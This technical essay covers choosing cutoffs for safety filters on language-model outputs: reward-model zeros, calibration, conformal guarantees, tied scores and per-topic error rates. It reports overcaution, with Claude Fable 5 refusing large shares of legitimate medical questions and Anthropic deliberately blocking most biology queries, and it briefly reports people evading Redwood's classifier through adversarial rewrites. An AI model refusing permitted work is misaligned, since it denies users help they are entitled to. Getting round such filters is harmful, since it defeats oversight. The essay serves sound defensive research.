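Raising rejections from 10% to 50% lowers acceptances from 90% to 50%, so the shift is

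log(0.5/0.9) − log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −2.2.

An output that raters would accept nine times in ten now scores 0 instead of 2.2, so a cutoff of 0 blocks everything worse than that. The ranking doesn't change, and a developer who knows the original shares can correct the scores by adding 2.2. Choosing more hard prompts for labelling doesn't move the zero, because the model predicts choices given the prompt. Raters will reject more outputs because more of them are unacceptable.

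Removing the rejections leaves only ordinary comparisons, which don't determine a zero for the score. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six levels of preference between two responses and a further option, "Neither response is valid", then excluded the annotations that used this option. This was reasonable for a dataset meant for comparing ways to train on preferences, but those annotations could have helped set a filter's cutoff.

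Keeping the annotations would still not have given the dataset a zero at "good enough", because the guidelines reserved the outside option for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. An answer with one serious mistake might be unacceptable to a user but still clearly better than its rival. The wording of the outside option therefore has to match the standard the filter will enforce.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can also vote that both replies are bad. The usual way of computing the site's ratings counts this as a tie, like a vote that the replies are equally good. This is enough for ranking models, but it discards whether the voter thought the replies were good or bad.

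Survey researchers have a similar problem with best-worst scaling, in which respondents pick the best and worst items from a short list. Researchers can tell from the answers which items people prefer, but not whether they would buy any of them. In one anchored version, respondents also say after each list whether all, some or none of the items meet a standard, such as being worth buying. An answer of "all" places every item above the boundary, and "none" places every item below it.

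The same question could work well for pairs of outputs. After choosing the better one, a rater could say whether both, one or neither is good enough. If only one is, it must be the output the rater preferred, so a single extra question labels both outputs. This gives the same information as the labels in Safe RLHF, provided the comparison and the labels concern the same quality.

### Graded preferences still have no zero

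Many datasets record how strongly a rater prefers one output to another, for example "slightly better" or "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model these grades by dividing the possible differences between two scores into intervals. If ζ_k is the upper boundary of grade k, the chance that a rater gives that grade or a lower one is

σ(ζ_k − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))).

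Training fits the boundaries between grades along with the scores. Suppose "better" covers differences from 1 to 3 and "much better" covers anything larger. Scores of 5 and 1 differ by 4, so "much better" is the most likely grade, and the same is true of −5 and −9. C(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as it does in Bradley-Terry, however many grades the raters have. Afsharrad and colleagues call the boundaries thresholds, but these thresholds apply to the difference between two outputs' scores, so a filter can't use them as a cutoff on a single output's score.

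Grades do provide more information about how large a difference is. On new data, the model predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. This could help in setting a cutoff with a safety margin, once the zero has been fixed by other means.

In practice, a strong preference can indicate absolute quality. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. With a difference that large, the better response must have one of the top two ratings and the worse response one of the bottom two. Most slight preferences came with a difference of one point, which can occur at any level of quality. The comparison loss doesn't use the fact that ratings are limited to five points, so it doesn't make this inference from strong preferences.

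### Scorers trained on ratings

Training a scorer to predict the ratings avoids the problem. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a scorer to minimise the squared error between its score and a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. A score of 3 is meant to mean the same thing on every prompt, and a developer can choose a cutoff by reading examples of each rating. But the predicted rating is an average, so a response that might deserve a 4 or a 0 can receive the same score as one that deserves a 2.

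The scorer trained on helpfulness ratings ranked outputs about as well as those trained on comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses, which made the test fairer than most. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, the ratings-trained scorer was 93.0% accurate. Of the scorers trained on comparisons, the standard Bradley-Terry version reached 91.5%, and a version that gave stronger preferences more weight reached 92.7%.

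Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons did better still, at 93.7%. The drawback for a filter is that the second stage no longer ties scores to the rating scale. The initial ratings probably still influence the score levels, but a score of 3 may no longer mean a rating of 3. A developer who wants to keep the rating scale should also include the rating loss in the second stage.

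*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scorer that gives each output a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. It calculates the chance that one output beats another as the chance that its grade is higher. Training on preferences alone pushes the chosen output towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both are good. To correct this, the method adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which correspond to grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. For a pair of good outputs, training then rewards only combinations in which both grades are between 7 and 9 and the chosen output has the higher grade.

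On RewardBench, training on the accept-or-reject labels reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the scorer's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a test on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad outputs selected by experts, it also moved most of the outputs' scores into the top and bottom ranges. These results suggest the scores reflect absolute quality, but the second test left out borderline outputs, where a filter makes most of its mistakes.

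Label quality also mattered. For general prompts, an AI model produced the labels and people made simple corrections. With these labels, a 32-billion-parameter scorer became slightly better at recognising correct answers (from 66.1% to 67.3%), but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper suggests label noise was responsible. On role-playing prompts with more careful human labels, results improved on every measure.

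### How far raters agree

A learned zero can be only as reliable as the judgements it is learned from. Agreement between raters is often reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A weighted version, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. For the preferences, it was initially 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and removed pairs with large disagreements or no clear winner.

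The value of 0.878 describes pairs selected partly because the annotators agreed on them, so it doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. A developer can drop disputed outputs from a training set, but the filter still has to accept or block similar outputs once it is deployed, and those are likely to lie close to the cutoff.

Raters reject some answers that an expert would expect them to accept. In GopherCite's tests on factual questions, they judged only 83.5% of the human reference answers to be both supported and plausible, although each came with a passage meant to contain the information. Some of the references may have been faulty, but a system that scores 80% on this test is close to the human score.

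Automated judges can disagree far more about absolute standards. Pandit and colleagues compared two scorers built on language models. One accepted 94 of 1,000 responses, and the other accepted 786 of the same responses. On responses from another model, they accepted 230 and 898, respectively. The scorers were trained on different labels, and the classifier's training data deliberately included safe responses with sensitive words. In Landesberg's 2026 benchmark, a general-purpose judge's grades for single answers agreed only moderately with the reference labels. Replacing human raters with a language model makes labels cheaper, but it may therefore also change the standard they represent.

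Whether rater errors shift the zero depends on their direction. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of acceptable outputs and 10% of unacceptable ones. If p is the true chance that an output is acceptable, the chance that a rater accepts it is 0.1 + 0.8p. An output with p = 0.5 still has an even chance of being accepted, so the zero stays in the right place. But even an output with p = 1 has only a 90% chance of being accepted, which corresponds to a score of 2.2, so a cutoff above 2.2 would block everything.

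The learned zero shifts when raters err in only one direction. If they miss the fault in 20% of unacceptable outputs but never reject an acceptable one, they accept an output with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that it is acceptable. This reaches 50% at p = 0.375, so a filter with a cutoff of 0 will accept some outputs that are probably unacceptable. Adding raters who miss the same faults won't help. The developer needs more careful judgements on some outputs, such as a specialist's check of answers that score close to 0.

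## Choosing the cutoff from labelled outputs

A scorer trained on accept-or-reject labels gives a score of zero to an output that a rater is as likely to accept as reject. Most developers would not send a customer an answer with an even chance of being bad, so they need a higher cutoff. How much higher depends on how much harm comes from accepting a bad output or rejecting a good one, and on how the scores of good and bad outputs are distributed, which developers can learn only from labelled outputs.

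### From costs to a cutoff

When the score is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, the cutoff is c₁/(c₁+c₂), where c₁ is the harm of sending an unacceptable answer and c₂ is the harm of blocking an acceptable one. If c₁ is 99 times c₂, the cutoff is 0.99, so the filter should block every answer with more than a 1% chance of being unacceptable.

The rule needs probabilities that are right for the mix of outputs the filter will meet. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe a guard model (a language model trained to detect harmful text) in which this dependence is easy to see. The guard estimates how likely a text would be if it were safe and how likely it would be if it were unsafe, and its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Their score is higher for unsafe text, so let r be its negative. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the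 text is acceptable are

r + log((1−b)/b),

where b is the base rate. Lek and colleagues put the cutoff at 0, which is right if half of all texts are unsafe and the two errors cost the same. If only 2% are unsafe, the cutoff for equal costs is −3.9. If a false acceptance also costs 99 times as much as a false rejection, the log-odds have to exceed log 99, or 4.6, and the cutoff becomes 0.7. A cutoff of 0 comes close to that only because its two assumptions are wrong in opposite directions.

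Other defaults also imply a cost ratio. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guard classifiers, calls a cutoff optimal if it maximises the Youden index, which amounts to minimising a + f, the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The expected cost per output is

b·a·c₁ + (1−b)·f·c₂.

Minimising a + f therefore minimises the cost only if c₁/c₂ = (1−b)/b. The required ratio is 1 on a test set that is half harmful, like the one in that study, and 49 at a base rate of 2%.

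### What recalibration can and cannot change

Guard models are often overconfident, so their scores are poor estimates of probability. Lek and colleagues report a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.0875 for their guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used one. Both figures are many times the 1% risk that the filter in the example has to recognise. Even a guard with a small average error could be poorly calibrated on the few outputs near the cutoff.

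Developers can correct scores with a second set of labelled outputs. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by one number T, chosen to fit the labels. With T = 2, a claimed probability of 0.999 becomes 0.969, so an output that passed a cutoff of 0.99 no longer does. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) used this method to reduce the calibration error of a small guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. But dividing by T leaves a log-odds score of zero, or a probability of 0.5, unchanged, so temperature scaling can't move a misplaced zero or remove prompt offsets.

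Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps the score to the share of acceptable outputs. It can move the zero and correct almost any distortion that preserves order, but it needs many labels around the cutoff. If the 50 highest-scoring calibration outputs are all acceptable, the top step is 100%. But if 5.8% of such outputs were unacceptable, a sample of 50 would still contain only acceptable ones 5% of the time, so the fitted 100% greatly overstates the evidence that these outputs meet a 1% limit.

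Neither method can reverse the order of two outputs or separate two with the same score. A developer who chooses the cutoff by rank, for example so that 1% of the unacceptable calibration outputs pass, gets the same decisions with or without temperature scaling. This suggests working with ranks from the start and not treating the score as a probability.

### The conformal rule

Conformal calibration sets the cutoff from labelled outputs. The developer collects n unacceptable outputs not used in training the scorer and chooses α, the largest false acceptance rate to allow. Let k be α(n+1), rounded down. The cutoff τ is the kth-highest of the n scores, and the filter accepts only outputs that score strictly above τ.

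With 499 unacceptable outputs and α = 1%, k is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so the cutoff is the fifth-highest score. Suppose we add one new unacceptable output to the 499, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. If all 500 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500. It scores above the cutoff only if at most four calibration outputs score higher, which puts it in the top five of the 500. The probability of this is 5/500, or exactly 1%.

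The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the scores or the quality of the scorer. Even random scores would satisfy the limit, although the filter would then block about 99% of the good outputs too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply the rule to a robot's planned movements. Their score is higher for dangerous actions, so their cutoff is the kth-lowest score. They point out that a poor classifier has the same bound on its misses as a good one but typically blocks more safe actions. They also state the minimum sample, n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is 99 unacceptable outputs for a 1% limit and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, k is 0, and the filter must block everything to meet the limit.

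The proof does require the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If testers wrote the calibration examples to fool the scorer and ordinary users trigger the real failures, the new output isn't equally likely to take each rank. Using several outputs from one prompt is also a problem, because they share a prompt offset. A set of 499 outputs from 50 prompts carries less information than 499 independent outputs, and the top five may all come from one prompt. Chen and Li (2026) avoid this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* by calibrating a filter for mathematical answers on a single answer from each family of related problems.

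Chen and Li also limit a different rate, the share of all problems for which the system submits a wrong answer (ba instead of a in the notation used here). Their score measures how improbable the least likely tenth of the words in an answer were according to the model, so lower is better. On a hard set of problems, calibration with a limit of 6.5% reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8%. Correct submissions exceeded wrong ones by 10.8 points, so the system submitted a correct answer to 16.6% of the problems. About 26% of the answers it submitted were therefore wrong, which is probably more than a user would expect after hearing that the filter held errors to 6.5%.

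*LEC* (2025) limits the share of errors among accepted answers, which is the error rate users see. Raising the cutoff can increase this rate, because it may remove a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones. The simple rank argument therefore doesn't apply, and *LEC* derives a separate condition on the calibration data.

### From an average guarantee to a confident one

The conformal limit of 1% applies to the false acceptance rate averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The rate for the cutoff from any one set may exceed 1%. With 499 unacceptable outputs in the set, this happens whenever fewer than five of them score above the 99th percentile for all unacceptable outputs, which has a probability of 44% under the binomial distribution. For one calibration set in twenty, the rate is above 1.8%.

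A developer who has to promise something about this particular filter can ask for 95% confidence over calibration sets instead. Take the strictest choice, a cutoff at the highest score of any unacceptable calibration output. The filter's false acceptance rate is above 1% only if none of the n outputs came from the top 1%, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

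so the developer needs at least 299 unacceptable outputs. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995.

The Neyman-Pearson order-statistic rule extends this to less strict cutoffs. It sets the cutoff at the kth-highest score, using the largest k for which there is at most a 5% chance that fewer than k of the n outputs fall in the top α. With 499 outputs and a 1% limit, k is 2, so the cutoff moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. The table compares how many unacceptable outputs each guarantee needs for a 1% limit.

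| Cutoff at the | 1% on average | 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 99 | 299 |
| Second-highest | 199 | 473 |
| Third-highest | 299 | 628 |
| Fifth-highest | 499 | 913 |

A larger sample lets the developer meet the same limit with a lower cutoff, which blocks fewer good outputs.

These numbers include only unacceptable outputs. If 2.4% of a model's outputs are unacceptable, finding 299 of them takes about 12,500 labels, and finding 2,995 takes about 125,000. Searching for likely failures to reduce labelling, whether with keywords or the scorer itself, breaks exchangeability because the failures that are easy to find may score differently from the rest.

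*Beyond Red-Teaming* uses a smaller sample, with 100 harmful texts. It sets an optimal cutoff and a more cautious one at the boundary where the guard catches every known harmful text. It accurately describes the cautious cutoff as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data. For new harmful texts from the same source, though, a sample of this size can only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%.

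Some developers want to look at the whole range of cutoffs before choosing, and they need a bound that holds for all of them at once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses such a bound for a cutoff set on safe examples. If the filter blocks a share q of m safe calibration examples, then with confidence 1−δ it blocks at most

q + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

of new ones. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed 1% guarantees no more than 5.3%. Shrinking the term to 1 point takes more than 18,000 examples. The order-statistic rule needs far fewer because it makes a claim about one cutoff only. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* also warns that a limit on blocked safe text doesn't limit the unsafe text that gets through.

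In a method called Learn Then Test, the developer lists candidate cutoffs before seeing any calibration labels, then tests each one against the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. The developer can use any cutoff for which the test rejects that hypothesis. Testing more cutoffs increases the chance of wrongly approving at least one, so each test has to be stricter. To keep that chance at or below 5% with 20 candidates, each test can use an error probability of 0.25%, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% false acceptance rate from 299 to 597. Testing the cutoffs from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first test that does not reject the hypothesis, avoids this increase.

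The method is most useful for rates that don't fall steadily as the cutoff rises, such as the share of errors among accepted outputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach to image classification. It calculates an upper limit on that share for every combination of scoring method, cutoff and sample size on a fixed list. These limits all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. It then picks the eligible combination that accepts the most images. For developers who filter a finished dataset once, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) applies an exact test to the share of unsafe items in each possible selection, using a random sample of labels from the same dataset. Its guarantee covers only that dataset.

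### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough published attempt to set a very strict cutoff on a language model filter, though its models are tiny by current standards. The system, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that didn't injure any character. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability of injury in each and rejected those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.0018, for example, meant accepting a sentence only when its estimated probability of being harmless exceeded 0.9982.

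The researchers did not mean that probability to be taken literally. They had repeated injurious examples up to five times in the training data and counted every "Unsure" label as an injury, and both choices raise the estimates. If fivefold repetition were the only distortion, a reported 5% would mean an actual probability of about 1%.

The team looked for the strictest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, rather than starting from a limit on missed injuries. To measure quality, contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered sentences for each prompt and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers could then simulate any threshold by counting how often the sentences that would pass had won these comparisons. A win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval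 stayed above 48%, which gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021 for four versions of the classifier. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, filtered sentences won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons with unfiltered ones.

Comparisons were enough to check that filtered stories were no worse than unfiltered ones. To identify injuries, the team used labels.

To count the classifier's errors, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new sentences, of which raters labelled 2,447 injurious. Three versions of the classifier each let 2 of these through, and the fourth let 3 through. The four versions also rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless sentences. Two misses in 2,447 is a false acceptance rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have needed about 6,300 injurious sentences if the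 number of misses stayed at two.

Readers of the filtered stories would see far fewer injuries than that, because most sentences are harmless even before filtering. The final version of the classifier accepted about 73,700 harmless sentences and 2 injurious ones, so about one in 37,000 accepted sentences was injurious. If the false acceptance rate were at its upper limit of 0.3%, that could rise to one in 10,000. Without a filter, one sentence in 41 was injurious.

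Ziegler and colleagues also corrected for resampling. In use, the system draws new sentences until one passes, so even a prompt whose sentences mostly fail ends up with an accepted one. Such prompts contribute few accepted sentences to the test set, so the researchers weighted each prompt by one over its acceptance rate. They estimated that 0.0022% of accepted sentences were injurious, with an interval from 0 to 0.0056%. They caution that the interval is probably too narrow, since the sample could be missing a few rare prompts with large weights.

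The system could use such a strict threshold because a false rejection did very little harm. It rejected between 50% and 60% of the sentences it drew, and each time it simply drew another. For a filter that replaces a blocked answer with an apology, losing a quarter of the good answers would be a serious problem. At the 99-to-1 ratio from the earlier example, the two misses in the test would count for 198 units of harm and the false rejections for about 23,900, so a more lenient cutoff might well have been better.

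The low miss rate also applied only to ordinary stories. When contractors rewrote injurious passages to get them past the final classifier, using a tool that suggested words, they took an average of 26 minutes per success, compared with 13 for the version without adversarial training. In its retrospective on the project, Redwood Research wrote that it had originally aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. Two cutoffs with the same miss rate on random outputs can differ greatly in how easily a determined person gets around them.

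### Tied scores

The proof of the conformal rule assumed that no two scores are equal. Language models that grade outputs tend to use a few round numbers, so ties are common. Suppose that among 499 unacceptable outputs, 3 score 1.0, 40 score 0.95 and the rest score lower. The cutoff is the fifth-highest score, 0.95. A filter that accepts only scores above 0.95 lets through 3 of the 499, or 0.6%. One that also accepts 0.95 lets through 43, or 8.6%. The stricter filter keeps the guarantee because it rejects every output that ties with the cutoff. But if 12 of the unacceptable outputs had scored 1.0, the cutoff would be 1.0 and this filter would accept nothing.

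*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how ties affect email filters. It used the conformal rule to limit false rejections instead of false acceptances, so the calibration set was 2,000 legitimate emails. The argument is the same with the two groups swapped. The scorers were BERT, a small language model trained on the task, and two general models since superseded, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which gave each email a probability of being phishing, so a higher score was worse. For each scorer, the paper compared the conformal cutoff with a raw cutoff chosen on validation data, with a target of at most 1% false rejections for both. Recall is the share of unwanted emails the filter blocks, or 1−a.

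| Scorer | Distinct scores | False rejections, raw | False rejections, conformal | Recall, raw | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.887 | 0.564 |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw cutoff for all three scorers. Isotonic regression also did for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised false rejections to 1.3% for BERT. The matching results are expected, because with ten or eleven distinct scores, a transformation that preserves order leaves the cutoff between the same two values.

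GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.887 to 0.564 because its scores allowed too few possible cutoffs. Its filter could reject either 0.1% or 1.5% of legitimate emails, with nothing in between, so a 1% limit forced it to use the 0.1% cutoff, which let 44% of the unwanted emails through. Bista and colleagues conclude that this scorer is unusable at a 1% limit. The guarantee on rejected legitimate emails still held, but it did not cover recall.

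However, the comparison may overstate the conformal method's advantage. Claude's raw cutoff was supposed to limit false rejections to 1% on 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and a rate of 4.0% on the test emails is much too high to be due to chance. The rank correction would barely lower that rate, because with 2,000 emails it allows 19 false rejections in calibration where a plain 1% would allow 20. A possible cause is that the raw method used the 99th percentile as its cutoff and blocked every email tied at that value. If so, a raw cutoff that handled ties carefully would have done about as well as the conformal one.

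A scorer with ten possible values sorts outputs into ten groups, and the filter must accept or refuse each group as a whole. Mootz and colleagues prove that if such a filter accepts none of the unsafe cases in the data, it must also refuse every safe case that shares a group with an unsafe one. No choice of cutoff can avoid these refusals, so reducing them requires a scorer that produces finer scores.

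Averaging several runs is one way to get more distinct scores. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, a single run produced 33 distinct scores and a conformal recall of 0.285. The mean of three runs produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732, with false rejections at 0.5% in both cases. Using three runs triples the compute needed for scoring, and the developer must choose the number of runs before calibration.

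Breaking ties at random is cheaper. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, found that a language model's ratings of factual claims clustered on a few values, so they added random noise of up to 0.01 to each rating. Randomisation raised GPT-4o's recall on the emails to 0.800 with 1.1% false rejections, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number, and two runs disagreed on 7.0% of emails. That may be tolerable for filtering training data, but a bank would find it hard to explain why it gave one customer an answer and withheld the same answer from another.

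Bista and colleagues also tested the cutoffs on legitimate emails from a different source. BERT's filter, calibrated on the Enron company's emails, rejected 2.1% of the legitimate emails in the SpamAssassin collection, about twice the limit. GPT-4o's, calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, rejected 1.7%. Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions. If the two sources differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the guaranteed limit rises from α to α + ε. A developer rarely knows ε, and methods for data that change over time need further assumptions or fresh labels.

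### Saturated scores

Scores can also be too extreme to be useful. Na examined a 3-billion-parameter guard model that writes out its reasoning about a conversation before giving a verdict. The score was the probability of the verdict word, and 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. This is plausible for any model that reasons first, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict before the model writes it.

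That leaves almost nowhere to put a cutoff. When Na required the guard to block no more than 1% of harmless content, it kept only about 10% of its recall. Na's own guard scores content in one step, without written reasoning, and its scores spread over the whole range. The comparison covers one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and Na developed the competing guard, so it doesn't show that reasoning always makes a score useless for filtering.

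Averaging over several runs would probably help less here than it did with GPT-4o. When Na had the guard write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so the average of many runs would still be 0 or 1 for most outputs. A developer should first check whether rounding is part of the problem. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 1.00, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 13.8, so a cutoff can separate them if the software stores the log-odds. If the differences between scores this close to 1 are mostly noise, though, the extra digits won't improve the filter.

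### Label errors near the cutoff

A strict cutoff depends on very few labels. With 499 unacceptable outputs and a 1% limit, only the top five scores matter, and an acceptable output that a rater wrongly marked unacceptable is likely to be among them. Five such mistakes, 1% of the set, could determine the cutoff by themselves. The filter would then be safe but stricter than necessary, so it would reject more acceptable outputs.

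The opposite mistake, in which raters miss some unacceptable outputs, is worse because those outputs never enter the calibration set, and they may well be the ones the filter also wrongly accepts. If raters overlook 2% of unacceptable outputs and the filter accepts all of these, the 1% limit covers only the other 98%. The actual false acceptance rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, and a larger calibration set would not reveal this.

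In Redwood's test, two raters disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 sentences, and a third settled each case. The test found only two misses. Raters couldn't answer "Unsure" because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, and the researchers judged most of the missed injuries to be ambiguous. One was a remark to a character that he "didn't look so good last time I saw you". If one in 10,000 of the accepted sentences labelled harmless did contain an injury, there would be seven more misses.

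An expert's time is therefore best spent rechecking the calibration outputs with high scores, whichever label they have. Rechecking only those labelled unacceptable can remove outputs from the top of the list but never add any, so it can only lower the cutoff.

### Keeping the certifying data separate

The guarantees also require the developer to fix the scorer before looking at the calibration labels. A scorer trained on the calibration outputs will have learned to score those bad outputs low. New bad outputs will score higher, and more than 1% of them will get through. Choosing among scorers has a similar effect. If 20 versions of a filter all have actual false acceptance rates slightly above 1%, each has about a 5% chance of letting through none of 299 unacceptable outputs. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes the test, and the developer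 would naturally deploy that one.

Conformal calibration and the order-statistic rule use the same outputs to choose the cutoff and certify it. This is valid because the developer fixes the rule in advance and the proof accounts for choosing the cutoff from those outputs. If the developer then lowers the cutoff, even slightly, because the filter blocks too many good answers, the proof no longer applies. To try again validly, the developer needs new unacceptable outputs or must have planned for several attempts, as in Learn Then Test.

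Bista and colleagues recommend training the scorer, making all design choices on validation data, freezing everything including the prompt, and only then calibrating on outputs used for nothing else. Keeping these sets apart takes some care. In Redwood's project, a bug in the rewriting tool put 15 passages based on validation data into the training set, and the team noticed only after it had trained the final classifiers. The 15 passages were too few to affect which models the team selected, and the test set was not involved. But when calibrating on 499 outputs with a 1% limit, five leaked examples would be enough to move the cutoff.

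## One cutoff for many kinds of prompt

A limit of 1% on false acceptances applies to all unacceptable outputs taken together, so a filter can meet it and still fail badly on some kinds of prompt. Suppose 90% of a model's unacceptable outputs come from everyday questions, where the filter lets 0.2% of them through, and the other 10% come from legal questions, where it lets 8.2% through. The overall false acceptance rate is

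0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%.

Out of 10,000 unacceptable outputs, the filter accepts 18 of the 9,000 about everyday matters and 82 of the 1,000 about law, which is 1% overall. For a law firm that asks only legal questions, the filter accepts 8.2% of unacceptable outputs, about eight times the overall rate.

The conformal rule doesn't prevent this, because it bounds only the average. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal calibration to remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. They list as a limitation that their guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, warn that such methods may do systematically worse on the most safety-critical examples.

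### Error rates that differ by topic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a filter Anthropic built to block information about chemical weapons had very different error rates on different topics. The filter scores harm and blocks whatever scores above the cutoff. It wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused. On Anthropic's production traffic as a whole, it raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

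Sharma and colleagues explain that classifying complex technical content may take more subject knowledge than the classifier has. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer false rejections on both sets of questions at the same level of protection.

If that explanation is right, a separate cutoff for advanced chemistry would be of limited use. It would work well if the scorer overstated the harm of every output on the subject by the same amount, because moving the cutoff by that amount would remove the extra false rejections without letting more dangerous answers through. But if the scorer gives similar scores to harmless and dangerous graduate-level answers, only a better scorer will help.

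*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor to this filter flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That is again an average, and a filter could reach it by wrongly blocking 10% of the questions in a field that makes up 0.5% of traffic and blocking nothing else. During development, Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of general chats. One of them, a small probe on the language model's internal activations, still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others.

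The spread was wider for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of medical licensing questions, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 99.4% of rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the text tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes other independent testers who also met refusals or got answers from a weaker model.

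Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause from outside the company. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic gave one group of prompts a much higher cost of false acceptance. Anthropic has since reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although the new model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

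### Why each prompt can't have its own guarantee

No useful filter can guarantee the 1% limit for every single prompt without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The calibration set contains no outputs to a new prompt x, so we can't rule out that every unacceptable output to x scores exactly 9.7. To keep the limit in that case, the filter can accept at most 1% of the outputs to x that score 9.7. The same argument applies to every other score, so the filter would have to reject nearly all outputs to x, including acceptable ones.

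The filter treats good and bad outputs with the same score alike, so it also accepts at most 1% of the good outputs to x. This is no better than accepting 1% of outputs at random. Cherian and colleagues call the corresponding result in conformal prediction "vacuous". A useful guarantee must either cover sets of prompts large enough to appear in the calibration data or assume that similar prompts have similar scores.

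### A separate cutoff for each group

A developer can sort the unacceptable calibration outputs into groups, such as law, medicine and everyday questions, and choose a cutoff for each. The conformal rule still works because a new legal output is exchangeable with the legal outputs in the calibration set. In the opening example, legal questions would get a higher cutoff, and everyday questions could get a lower one.

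The main drawback is the amount of data needed. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires 299 unacceptable outputs per group, so 20 groups need 5,980. If about 2.4% of outputs are unacceptable, as in Redwood's test, finding 5,980 requires labelling roughly 250,000 outputs, and more if some groups are rare. The developer may collect extra prompts from a rare group, provided they are chosen at random within that group.

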